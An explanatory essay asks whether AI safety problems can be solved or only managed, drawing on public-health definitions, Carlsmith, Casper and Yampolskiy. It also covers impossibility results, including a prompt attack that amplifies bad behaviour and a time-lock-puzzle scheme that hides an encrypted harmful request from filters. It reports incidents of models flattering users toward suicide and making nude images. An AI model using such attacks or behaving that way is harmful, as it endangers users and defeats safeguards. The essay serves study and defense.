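# Can AI safety problems be solved, or only managed? What the answer means for evaluation and its incentives

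## What is the difference between solving a safety problem and managing it?

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, either through their own errors or through people's misuse of them. Some people in the field expect its problems to be solved permanently, though perhaps with difficulty. Others expect to keep managing them indefinitely, as a fire department keeps putting out fires. The difference affects what a test result can prove and whether a company may ever move its safety staff to other work.

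A harm category is a named kind of damage that an AI system can cause or help to cause, such as help with weapons, false statements or leaked data. For example, an online shop's AI assistant might look up names and addresses to answer questions about orders. Leaked data is a harm category for this shop because a stranger could get somebody else's address by sending the assistant a clever message.

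To find out how easily that happens, the shop can run an evaluation, which is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. It might pay a tester to spend a day posing as a forgetful customer and trying to get the assistant to reveal an address. A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation that uses a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule to compare systems. The shop could make one by writing 500 tricky messages, sending them to assistants from two suppliers and counting each assistant's leaks. A human tester can improvise, but the fixed list lets the shop compare the two assistants fairly.

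### Three end states

Now suppose the shop wants to be done with leaked addresses. There are at least three conditions it might have in mind.

The most ambitious claim is that the problem is eliminated, meaning that the designers have removed the cause of the failure, so it cannot occur under stated conditions. The shop could cut the assistant off from the address database and send customers to a login page instead, so that the assistant never receives an address it could give away. The evidence for this is an argument about the design that traces every route by which an address could reach the assistant and shows that each is closed. A thousand failed attacks would be much weaker evidence, because the next attack might work. Once the argument holds, work on that flaw may stop, as it largely can for a program whose developers have closed off SQL injection, an attack that slips commands to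 a database through a web form. Somebody still has to notice if the conditions change, for example when a colleague reconnects the database to support a new feature.

The shop may decide that it needs the database connection. It can then aim to have the problem reduced to a threshold, which means that the failure can still occur but someone has shown that its rate or expected damage lies below an agreed level. (How a developer or regulator picks the number is a question of its own.) Say the shop adds a filter on outgoing messages and will tolerate one leak per 100,000 conversations. Two quantities decide whether it meets that level. One is exposure, meaning how often a situation that could lead to the harm arises in real use; the other is how often the safeguard fails when it does. If one conversation in 1,000 contains an attempt to extract an address, and the filter misses one attempt in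 100, then

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

and the shop is exactly at its limit. If a video about the trick goes around and attempts become ten times as common, leaks become ten times as common too, although the filter is no worse than before. So the evidence has to include measurements from real use, with an honest margin of error, set against a level that the shop fixed beforehand. Work on improving the filter may stop once the shop is safely under the limit. The measuring may not.

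A problem is managed when continuing work keeps the risk at a tolerated level and the risk would rise if the work stopped. In this case, the shop employs people who read the logs every week and block each new trick as it appears. A low count of leaks last month shows only that the work succeeded last month, so the shop would also want to know how fast its staff found and closed the last few holes, and whether it can afford to keep them.

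The risk from a managed problem can also be below a threshold, and often will be, because "managed" describes what keeps the risk at its current level rather than how high that level is. Whether a problem is solved or managed, some risk remains after all safeguards have been applied, and people have to decide whether this residual risk is acceptable.

### How public health draws the line

Public health officials have had to make these distinctions for much longer. *The principles of disease elimination and eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) sets out definitions from a 1997 workshop on eradicating infectious diseases. The definitions differ mainly in how far an infection has to fall, over what area, and whether efforts to control it have to continue afterwards.

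| Term | What deliberate efforts have achieved | Must work continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases or deaths down to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrheal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | Zero cases of the disease in a defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infections | Zero infections with the agent in a defined area | Yes, or transmission may restart | Measles, polio |
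| Eradication | Zero infections worldwide, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent exists neither in nature nor in any laboratory | Nothing is left to guard against | None |

The word "elimination" can mislead readers who come from software, because public health uses it differently. An engineer who has eliminated a flaw has no more work to do on it, but a country that has eliminated measles must still vaccinate next year's babies. In the terms above, a disease that has been eliminated is a problem managed very well, while eradication is closer to removing a flaw from a design.

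Disease control also uses thresholds. The Carter Center, an American nonprofit that works on disease eradication, includes in its definitions the control of a disease to the point where it no longer counts as "a public health problem". It gives leprosy below one case per 10,000 people as an example, and describes the level as arbitrarily defined.

Some problems can be eradicated. Popular Science's *The Americas Just Eliminated Measles, But Vaccination Will Help It Stay Gone* (2016) dates the last naturally occurring case of smallpox to 1977, in Somalia. But few diseases qualify for eradication. Dowdle lists three main indicators: an intervention that interrupts transmission, practical tests that can find the infection, and an agent that needs humans for its life cycle and has no other vertebrate host. In 1993 an international task force reviewed more than 80 candidate diseases and judged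 six eradicable. Dowdle also cautions that a disease classed as not eradicable today can be reclassified tomorrow, if research produces a better tool or an obstacle turns out to matter less in practice than in theory. The same caution applies to calling any problem permanently unsolvable.

When people mistake a managed problem for a solved one, it can return, as measles did in the Americas. In 2016 a commission of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the regional arm of the World Health Organization, verified that the region had interrupted endemic measles transmission, and then disbanded. Andrus, Santos and colleagues recount in *Sustaining measles and rubella elimination* that many of the officials running national programs thought the goal had been achieved long ago and saw no reason for extra effort. Venezuela lost its measles-free status in 2018 and Brazil in 2019, and PAHO had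 to set up a new commission.

The Americas regained their measles elimination status in 2024 and kept it for about a year. In November 2025, PAHO withdrew Canada's status after a year-long outbreak of more than 5,000 cases, and the region lost its status as a result (Ljunggren and Steenhuysen, 2025, *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades*). The United States, which had held the status since 2000, lost it on November 17, 2026, along with Mexico and Bolivia. A country loses the status when the same lineage of the virus has circulated without interruption for 12 months or more, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

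The vaccine still worked, but vaccination coverage had not been kept up. Ljunggren and Steenhuysen report that two doses are 97% effective. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) puts measles vaccination among American kindergartners at 95.2% in the 2019–2020 school year and 92.4% in 2025–2026, against a target of 95%. It also reports 5,412 confirmed cases in 2026 by November 12, 96% of them in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. Even a fall of under three points can matter, because a national average hides the places where coverage is much lower, and PAHO (2025) wants 95% in every community. PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, said that elimination "is not a trophy that is won once and placed on a shelf", as quoted in Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026).

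Managing a problem can still greatly reduce its harm. Vaccination programs have not eradicated measles, but they cut deaths worldwide to about 72,000 in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2000, according to the WHO figures in ABC Color's *El sarampión disminuyó en todos sitios menos en América* (2026). Measles can still return, however. According to the same briefing, 59 countries had large or severe outbreaks in 2025, including 11 previously declared free of measles, and spending on immunization and surveillance had fallen.

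The PAHO commissions used a kind of evidence worth copying. Andrus and colleagues write that a commission looks at population immunity, the quality of surveillance and the capacity to respond quickly, as well as the number of cases. A country with poor surveillance may report no cases because it is missing them. Upkeep is probably harder for an AI developer than for a health ministry, because people who attack AI systems look for new tricks and the developer keeps replacing the system it has to protect.

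Even in public health, the terms are not settled. A year after experts had endorsed the existing definitions, a working group at a conference on eradication proposed replacing "elimination" with "regional eradication". The CDC, the American public health agency, published the group's report.

### Solving the alignment problem

*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, published by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in February 2025, is the most careful attempt to define "solved" for AI, though it covers only one category of harm, loss of control. The alignment problem is, roughly, how to get AI systems to act as their designers and users intend, and above all how to keep very capable ones from seeking power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith defines success for superintelligent AI, by which he means AI that is vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task.

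He starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. He uses Safety narrowly to mean that AI systems seeking power against human intentions don't become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases, whether or not anyone uses that access well. Failing to achieve Safety counts as failing on the alignment problem. Achieving Safety without Benefits is a "costly non-failure", and achieving both is a "victory".

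There are several ways not to fail, including avoiding the problem, handling it and solving it. Avoiding it means not building superintelligent AI agents. When Carlsmith wrote, he thought the world was still doing this, "though perhaps, not for much longer". Handling it means building such agents and staying safe, but without becoming able to safely use their main abilities. A laboratory might trust them only with mathematical research, or run them only in a very restrictive environment. Solving it means building the agents, achieving both Safety and Benefits, and being able to safely get the work the agents would do if they tried their best. Avoiding or handling the problem can still end in victory if something else, such as weaker or narrower AI systems, supplies the benefits.

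The definition doesn't depend on why the agents behave safely. If a laboratory got full and safe use out of them partly by limiting what they were able to do, that would count as a solution. Such limits presumably need maintenance, so a problem could be both solved in this sense and managed.

Carlsmith then considers five stricter standards and requires none of them. Safety at all scales would mean being in a position to go on safely to the most powerful AI agents that can be built. He thinks people today shouldn't try to work all of that out in advance, and that different techniques may work at different levels. Fully competitive safety adds that the safe developer can keep pace with even extremely incautious rivals, so safety must take almost no extra time or money. He asks only that the extra time and money be low enough to prevent a loss of control given the rivals who actually exist,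 most of whom have their own reasons to avoid one.

Permanent safety would rule out loss of control for good. He is suspicious of wanting this, because it seems to him like an attempt to control the future too tightly. Near-term safety would cover only the first few decades after superintelligence arrives. He leaves this out too, partly to keep his subject technical and partly because some ways of stabilizing the world, such as heavy top-down control, are frightening in themselves.

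Complete alignment would require AI systems that fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. The traditional case for it assumes that a superintelligence will pursue its long-term goals without limit and resist correction, so even a small error in those goals would ruin the future. Carlsmith doesn't take those premises for granted. He expects that restrictions on what a system can do, rules of conduct built into its motivations, and the ability to shut it down can all contribute to safety. His approach does require systems that are willing to help keep their successors safe.

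Carlsmith's main reason for stopping at the weaker definition is that anyone who meets it gains safe, superintelligent help in meeting the harder standards. This is a good reason not to require safety at all scales, because if superintelligent systems that are honestly trying can't find a safe way to build stronger ones, people working today wouldn't have found one either. It is a weaker reason not to require near-term safety, because help is useful only to someone with the time and power to act on it. Carlsmith accepts that, on his definition, one developer may solve the problem while a rogue system is already loose elsewhere or more reckless rivals hold most of the power, and that disaster may soon follow.

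Carlsmith acknowledges that it sounds strange to say somebody solved a problem and later failed on it. "Solved" does suggest that the matter is closed, and a reader who sees the word in a headline will not know about the five things his definition leaves out. But the idea is ordinary. Canada eliminated measles and later lost its elimination status, and this isn't paradoxical because the public-health definition of elimination includes the need for continued work. Carlsmith is describing a milestone reached at a particular time, and a name that sounded like a milestone would cause less confusion.

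The same confusion can arise in a case as small as the online shop. Suppose its assistant leaks one address per 200,000 conversations, half the rate the shop tolerates, and three employees keep it there by patching against new tricks every week. The finance director and the security engineer both accept these figures. The director calls the problem solved because the shop is under its limit. The engineer disagrees because the flaw is still in the design and leaks would rise again if the three employees left. Another month of data would not settle the matter, because they disagree about which end state counts as solved.

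## Why do some researchers say AI safety will never be finished, and what do others answer?

The shop's finance director and security engineer were arguing about a single flaw. Some researchers take the engineer's side about AI safety as a whole, and expect the work to continue for as long as people use the technology. Their reasons differ a good deal, so a reply that answers one may not answer another.

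### A problem with no stopping rule

The oldest argument comes from city planning. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, objected to the idea that experts could solve social problems in the way engineers solve technical ones. People in a diverse society want different things, so there are no definitive and objective answers to find. They called such problems "wicked", in the sense of tricky rather than evil, and gave them ten properties:

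1. The problem has no definitive formulation.
2. It has no stopping rule.
3. Solutions are good or bad, rather than true or false.
4. No test, immediate or final, shows that a solution worked.
5. Every attempt counts, because planners can't learn by harmless trial and error.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions.
7. Each wicked problem is essentially unique.
8. Each may be a symptom of another problem.
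9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines what they try.
10. Planners have no right to be wrong, since other people live with the results.

The lack of a stopping rule matters most here. A sudoku is finished when the grid is full, but a city trying to reduce poverty has no point at which the work is complete, and it stops when the money or patience runs out.

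Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, applies the idea to AI in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025). The book distinguishes wicked problems from puzzles and ordinary problems. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a page of exercises on the textbook's website, gives an example of each. A school timetable is a puzzle, because the planner has all the information at the start. A refrigerator that doesn't cool is an ordinary problem, because a mechanic has to investigate but will know when it works again. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem, because trying to fix it can cause other problems. When one university campus banned single-use water bottles, people who had forgotten their reusable ones bought more sugary drinks.

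His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems and the societies that use them are complex systems, whose reactions nobody can fully predict.
2. Problems that arise in complex systems are likely to be wicked.
3. It may never be possible to say that a wicked problem has been solved.
4. So AI safety will require ongoing effort, and people may never be able to call it "solved".

Unlike Rittel and Webber, Hendrycks expects trial and error to be necessary, although he warns that an attempt can make things worse.

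The best support for his view is that complex systems react against measures that worked at first. Antibiotics prevented an estimated 150,000 deaths from bacterial illness in the United States in 1952. Bacteria then evolved resistance, and by 2019 resistant strains were killing more than 35,000 Americans a year. People who attack AI systems also adapt, and they can do it faster than bacteria evolve. Hendrycks suggests changing the conditions that produce a problem instead of countering it indefinitely. The Netherlands did this when it built cycle paths rather than only restricting cars, and a 2018 report he cites found that about 27% of trips there were by bicycle. In the shop, this would mean disconnecting the address database instead of blocking one trick after another.

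The problem with the argument is its third step. Hendrycks lists the eradication of smallpox among the successful interventions in wicked problems, but smallpox had a stopping rule, which wicked problems are supposed to lack. Either smallpox wasn't a wicked problem, or some wicked problems can be finished. It seems more natural to say that human health as a whole is wicked, but smallpox was a part of it that people could finish. AI safety might have parts like that too, so calling the whole field wicked doesn't settle whether a particular problem, such as the shop's leak, can be solved.

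Gruetzemacher (2018) goes further than Hendrycks in *Rethinking AI strategy and policy as entangled super wicked problems*, arguing that developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, poses "a new degree of 'wickedness'". This could be true of AGI, but the same question about the parts would remain.

### The nuclear comparison

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on safeguards for AI models and on AI governance, made a more political argument in March 2025. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, he described safety as an "ongoing, unsexy struggle".

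Casper argues that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either a small coalition will monopolize the technology or it will spread. He expects it to spread, because earlier transformative technologies did and because no country managed to use nuclear weapons to control the world in the 1940s. Once AI has spread, some of its developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. Technical alignment makes a system do what its operators want, so it can't protect anyone from operators who want to do harm. Nor can it prevent harm that results from many people's separate choices. Casper concludes that the danger will remain however good the engineering gets, and that the main work is to build government capacity, transparency and preparedness for disasters.

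Casper's main example is nuclear technology. He calls its "alignment" problem virtually solved, because power stations reliably make electricity and warheads reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. But the world is still in danger of nuclear war, for institutional reasons. In a June 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, Casper added that the 1960s were an especially dangerous decade, and that getting through it didn't make anybody safe from nuclear war afterwards.

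The nuclear comparison shows that people can solve a technical problem and remain in danger. It is less helpful on whether the technical problem of AI resembles the nuclear one, because a warhead has no goals. One commenter under the essay complained that Casper had left out the danger the field was founded to address, which is AI with goals of its own.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made a related objection in a comment on Casper's essay. He denied that people who work on technical alignment generally think it is enough, since they talk about governance and competition all the time. But he insisted that technical alignment is necessary, because without it more and more people will get a profitable recipe for building powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die. He argued that to survive, humanity must either never build superintelligence or do two hard things: find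 practices that make it safe and get everyone to follow them. Byrnes compared such practices to the highest level of biological containment, which was worth inventing even though some laboratories still study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions.

Casper replied that he is glad such precautions exist, and that his complaint is about how much attention alignment gets. He also said that people are more likely than not "already sufficiently good at it". The two disagree mainly about this last claim, because Byrnes expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder. Byrnes said Casper should have written two posts, one announcing that alignment is easy and another that governance is in trouble. He would have agreed with the post about governance. The nuclear comparison can't settle whether he is right to reject the claim that alignment is easy.

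Another commenter disputed the word "neverending", arguing that the critical period will last a few decades at most, during which people will hand over control to much more capable successors, such as AI systems or enhanced humans. The commenter argued that these successors won't have today's institutional problems, because being smarter solves most coordination problems. Casper suspected that this assumed ordinary institutions would lose control to a small regime. The commenter denied it and said that smarter systems could improve institutions by honest means, much as earlier technologies had forced governments to change how they operate.

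If governments fail to coordinate because they can't verify each other's promises or predict the results, more intelligence should help a great deal. It helps less if they want incompatible things, which is the situation Rittel and Webber had in mind. Peter Levine's *can AI solve "wicked problems"?* raises the same question about public policy. Even if the commenter is right, people would still have to manage the problem for a few decades before the handover, which is a long time to keep up a safety program.

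A later commenter found Casper's view exhausting but plausibly correct, and thought it especially likely to be the right mindset if survival depends on a fairly long pause in the riskiest AI research. During such a pause, people would have to keep enforcing the rules for years without help from the smarter systems that were supposed to make those rules unnecessary.

### The same message in different hands

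Casper also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that AI safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it and how.

Suppose the shop asks a model to write a message telling customers that a parcel couldn't be delivered and asking them to confirm their address through a link. A thief sends another copy of the model the same request, word for word, and later adds the link to a fake website. Refusing both requests leaves the shop without its message, while accepting both helps the thief. Training on the wording can't produce a model that helps only the shop, because the difference between the two requests lies outside the conversation.

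The general argument is that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use by examining the model alone. This is because whether an output causes harm depends partly on the user and the setting, and the model often has no reliable information about either.

This seems right, but there are still two ways to finish a problem. One is to eliminate it from a whole system under stated conditions. For example, disconnecting the shop's address database would work no matter who is typing.

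The other way applies to knowledge or abilities that almost nobody needs for an innocent purpose. If developers could remove a dangerous ability from a model so thoroughly that nobody could restore it, they would reduce the harm in every setting at once. Casper works on a version of this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He told Shapira that his main technical project is to make safeguards that survive when somebody retrains the model on harmful data. Many harms, though, depend on ordinary abilities, such as writing a polite message about a parcel.

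### A perpetual safety machine

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the most pessimistic argument. He writes in *The uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence* that AI, including superintelligence, "could never be fully controlled". On the Lex Fridman podcast, he compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI risk expressed on that podcast. The table below condenses their version of Yampolskiy's argument and gives a reply to each premise.

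| Yampolskiy's premise | A reply |
|---|---|
| A perpetual motion machine is impossible, and permanent control of superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine". | The laws of physics forbid perpetual motion. Unless a mathematical proof supplies a similar law about control, the comparison only restates the conclusion. |
| Guaranteeing safety means writing the most complex software ever with no bugs, and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. | Most bugs don't cause catastrophes, and engineers can add backups that limit the damage when one part fails. |
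| AI systems will keep learning, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet malicious people. | Developers could refuse to build or release systems that modify themselves freely, though competition may tempt them. |
| Formal verification, which means proving mathematically how a program behaves, can approach certainty but never reach it. | People accept less than certainty for aircraft and bridges. They may be able to accept it here if the remaining risk is small enough. |
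| Existential mistakes allow no second chance. | If capabilities grow gradually, smaller failures may come first and give people time to learn. |

The last reply is close to the view of Yann LeCun, the AI researcher whom Koçak and colleagues contrast with Yampolskiy. LeCun expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. For example, he thinks personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages from other AI systems, as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly enough that nobody keeps a decisive lead. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two men agree about the present state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

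LeCun, the more optimistic of the two, describes safety work as a "cat and mouse game" in which each breakthrough brings new countermeasures, and he doesn't predict that it will end. Yampolskiy doesn't treat endless management as a safe fallback, because patching after each failure can't work if a single failure is fatal.

His argument is strongest against a guarantee that lasts forever. If the chance of catastrophe in any year is always $p$, the chance of at least one catastrophe in $n$ years is

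$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, this is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But the result changes if the annual risk falls quickly enough. Suppose it starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every year. Then the total chance of catastrophe, over all future years, can't exceed

$$0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + \dots = \frac{0.01}{1-0.9} = 10\%$$

A 10% chance of catastrophe is terrible, but it is very different from certainty. So the fact that no year is perfectly safe isn't enough for Yampolskiy's argument. He also needs a reason why people can't keep reducing the risk. Of his premises, those about self-modification and malicious people could provide one.

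### Closing problems one at a time

Each of these arguments is about safety as a whole, safety in every setting, or safety forever. Someone who thinks that safety problems can be solved doesn't have to claim any of these. They can argue like this:

1. "AI safety" is a name for many separate failures with separate causes.
2. Researchers can isolate many of these failures, reproduce them and measure them.
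3. Once they understand a cause, they can remove it or reduce the failure to an agreed level, and other developers can copy what they did.
4. Each problem they close leaves more people and money for the rest, so most of the work can be finished even if the field never is.

Hendrycks's talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (2023) gives an example of isolating problems. It divides the field into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (detecting them), alignment (making models less hazardous in themselves) and systemic safety (improving the institutions around them), then describes problems that researchers could already study separately.

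One was proxy gaming, in which a system learns to score well on an imperfect measure of what its designers want. To study it, researchers train a good scoring model on real human comparisons and treat its scores as correct. They use that model to produce artificial comparisons, train a smaller scoring model on them, and then train a system to score well on the smaller model. If the two models' scores diverge, the researchers have caught the system gaming its measure without needing a person to judge every answer.

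Another was detecting trojans, hidden instructions that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers can plant a trojan themselves, so they can check whether a detector has found it.

Hendrycks told his audience to pursue several kinds of research instead of looking for "a monolithic solution", and he did not claim that these problems would soon be solved. He explained that in trojan research, one side hides trojans that are harder to detect while the other builds better detectors, and both improve. Isolating a problem lets researchers see progress, but an opponent may still keep them from solving it.

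Casper has since been more optimistic about the technical side. In June 2026 he told Shapira that alignment would be "sufficiently solvable in practice". He added that if researchers could make open-weight models ten times as resistant to tampering, the technical problems might be solved well enough for him to leave technical research and work only on governance. Shapira said that two earlier guests, Andrew Critch and Roko Mijic, also expect alignment to be fairly easy. Casper's optimism can fit with his essay on a "neverending" challenge, because he seems to mean that failures can be reduced to a threshold rather than eliminated.

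Casper cites incidents from 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users excessively, at times to the point of coaching people in suicide. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler and later let users make nude images of real people. Casper says researchers understood the models' relevant weaknesses by the end of 2023, and that preventing the nude images required only stricter permissions. He expects that for every catastrophe that happens even though a well-meaning developer followed the best technical practice, there will be 10 or 100 in which somebody ignored it or wanted to cause harm.

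If Casper is right about the causes, the incidents support the first three steps of the argument above and count against the last one. Researchers had the knowledge, but companies didn't apply it, much as the measles vaccine kept working while vaccination rates fell. But three incidents that he picked can't establish a ratio of 10 to 1, let alone 100 to 1. By his account, none of them involved an AI agent carrying out a complex task, so they are weak evidence of how such agents might fail.

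A fix for one model may also not carry over to the next. Hendrycks warns that a small, safe system may not stay safe when developers scale it up, because new behavior can appear. Developers therefore have to check each new model for problems they fixed in the last one.

### What a list of categories leaves out

People need a list of problems to solve them one at a time. Hendrycks's textbook divides catastrophic risks into four categories: malicious use, the race between companies or countries, organizational failures, and rogue AI systems. Casper sorts catastrophes by cause. Some arise from complex effects across society, and others from the actions of identifiable people, which range from pure accidents to deliberate acts.

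Lists like these let specialists divide the work, and they allow different standards for different harms. They also show what kind of evidence would help. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on three topics and found that the conclusions actually contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, 37% of those about jobs, and 26% of those about human relationships. The disputes about existential risk and jobs came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. Values and definitions mattered more in the disputes about relationships, such as whether comfort from an artificial companion counts as real connection. Better measurements could settle some of the arguments about jobs, but they are less likely to settle arguments about what counts as a friend.

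The categories overlap, however. The users who made nude images with Grok used it maliciously, but what the company permitted was also an organizational failure, and a rush to beat competitors might have contributed. In Casper's scheme, the users acted deliberately, while the company was closer to carelessness, in the middle of the range. Different people could count this as one incident or several, and a company can make one category look better by filing incidents under another. Hendrycks acknowledges that many of the risks in his book cut across its categories.

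Whether an output is harmful also depends on context. The message about the parcel is harmless when the shop sends it but fraudulent when the thief does. A list of forbidden outputs can't record that difference, so a benchmark built from such a list will miss it.

Separate limits can also hide the total. Suppose a regulator has 20 categories and tolerates a 1% chance of a serious accident in each of them every year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

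$$1-0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

Every category has met its limit, but the public faces a serious accident about once every five or six years.

The lists also change over time. Hendrycks recalled in 2023 that "safety" had at one time come to mean only self-driving cars, which was one reason some people began saying "alignment" instead. Casper observes that research agendas from 2015 to 2020 bear only a limited resemblance to the main problems of 2025. Some omissions are deliberate. Hendrycks leaves out misinformation, malfunctions and privacy breaches because other authors already cover them well. That is reasonable in a textbook about catastrophes, but the online shop couldn't use his four categories as a checklist, because they don't cover a stranger persuading its assistant to reveal a customer's address.

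## Do mathematical proofs show that some harms cannot be eliminated?

A company can work through its list of harms one at a time, but some harms might remain however much it spends. Proving this would require an impossibility result, which is a proof that no method can meet a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion lacked such a result, but several theorems might qualify.

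People also use the word "impossible" when they have no proof. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, who noticed that the word can mean either a mathematical proof from specified axioms or "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky had always meant the second. Yampolskiy aims for a proof. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover the easier cases. But if the hardest case can't be solved, the easier ones might still be.

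### One checker for every program

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, such as "never reveals a customer's address". The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what the program does and not how its code is written.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose the online shop had a perfect leak checker. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P in isolation, where it can't leak anything, and then reveals an address if P stops. The new program leaks exactly when P stops, so checking it for leaks would show whether P stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every P, so a perfect leak checker can't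 exist.

The theorem doesn't prevent someone from writing a particular program and proving it safe. Yampolskiy himself says that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, because people can verify its source code. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Many programming languages come with checkers that reject any program they can't show to be well formed, including some that would have worked. The shop could accept a leak checker like that, since it can rewrite a harmless program that the checker rejects.

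*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to AGI and argues that no checker can be infallible, complete and fast at once, where "complete" means that it approves every safe system. The paper accepts that people can check a single fixed version of a general system, but argues that no algorithm can extend that check to later versions when the system changes itself. Having a second AGI supervise the first doesn't help, because somebody would have to check the supervisor.

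A developer could give up completeness here too, by keeping the checker out of the system's reach and accepting only changes that come with their own proof. The system would lose some improvements that were safe but hard to prove safe, and competitors who skipped the proofs might get ahead, but neither drawback makes safety impossible.

Today's language models are also more limited than the programs in Rice's theorem. A fixed model that accepts messages of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But there are about $10^{4699}$ possible messages of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A proof of safety would have to use the model's structure instead of trying every input.

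### Behavior that training leaves behind

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. This makes bad behavior rarer, but usually not impossible. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) asked whether making bad behavior rare is enough when someone deliberately tries to elicit it.

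They describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is a source of text that behaves badly, $P_+$ is a source that behaves better, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. The assumptions are that $\alpha$ is above zero, that the bad source keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt, and that each new sentence it writes can be distinguished from what the better source would have written. The number $\beta$ measures how distinguishable the two sources are per sentence.

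An attacker then gives the model text that the bad source would be likely to write. The model continues in the same vein, because such text is evidence about which source is speaking. On average, each sentence multiplies the odds in favor of the bad source by at least $e^\beta$. The theorem guarantees that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

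where $\epsilon$ is how close the attacker wants to get to fully bad behavior.

Suppose the bad source starts with a weight of one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5, so each sentence the attacker adds multiplies its odds by about 148. After four sentences the odds are about 1 to 2, and after five they are about 72 to 1 in its favor. If the developer made the initial weight a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about 1.4 more sentences. Having the model write 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one would have about the same effect.

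Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model from Meta. They trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable, then fed the copy's text to the original model. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, and a standard prompt telling it to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also found that $\beta$ was about five times as large for the RLHF-trained model as for one without that training. They conjecture from this that the training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to bring out.

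The theorem doesn't apply if developers remove the bad source entirely, so that $\alpha$ is zero. A model can meet this condition even if it gives every possible string of text some tiny probability, as language models commonly do. The attack amplifies a source that keeps misbehaving in a recognizable way, and scattered improbable strings don't form one. A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent might print a correct recipe by extraordinary luck, but prompting it with a few sentences in the right style wouldn't make that likely.

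Developers can also limit the length of prompts or, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, intervene inside the model while it is running. The theorem describes real models only to the extent that their bad behavior comes from something like a separate source. The experiment gives some evidence that it does, but it used a specially trained copy as a stand-in for that source, because nobody knows how to extract one from a model.

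### Filters that are faster than the model

A company could instead put a filter in front of the model to block harmful prompts, and would want the filter to use much less computing power than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. For example, a tiny puzzle might start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The answer is 16. Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power $2^{10}$, or 1,024, but only the exponent's remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 matters. That remainder is 4, and $2^4$ is 16. If 77 is replaced by a number hundreds of digits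 long, there is no known way for anyone else to find its factors in a reasonable time, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The attack works like this:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts has to make random choices between words, and the attacker uses these digits to make the choices. The result reads like an ordinary message.
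3. The model recovers the digits from the message, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
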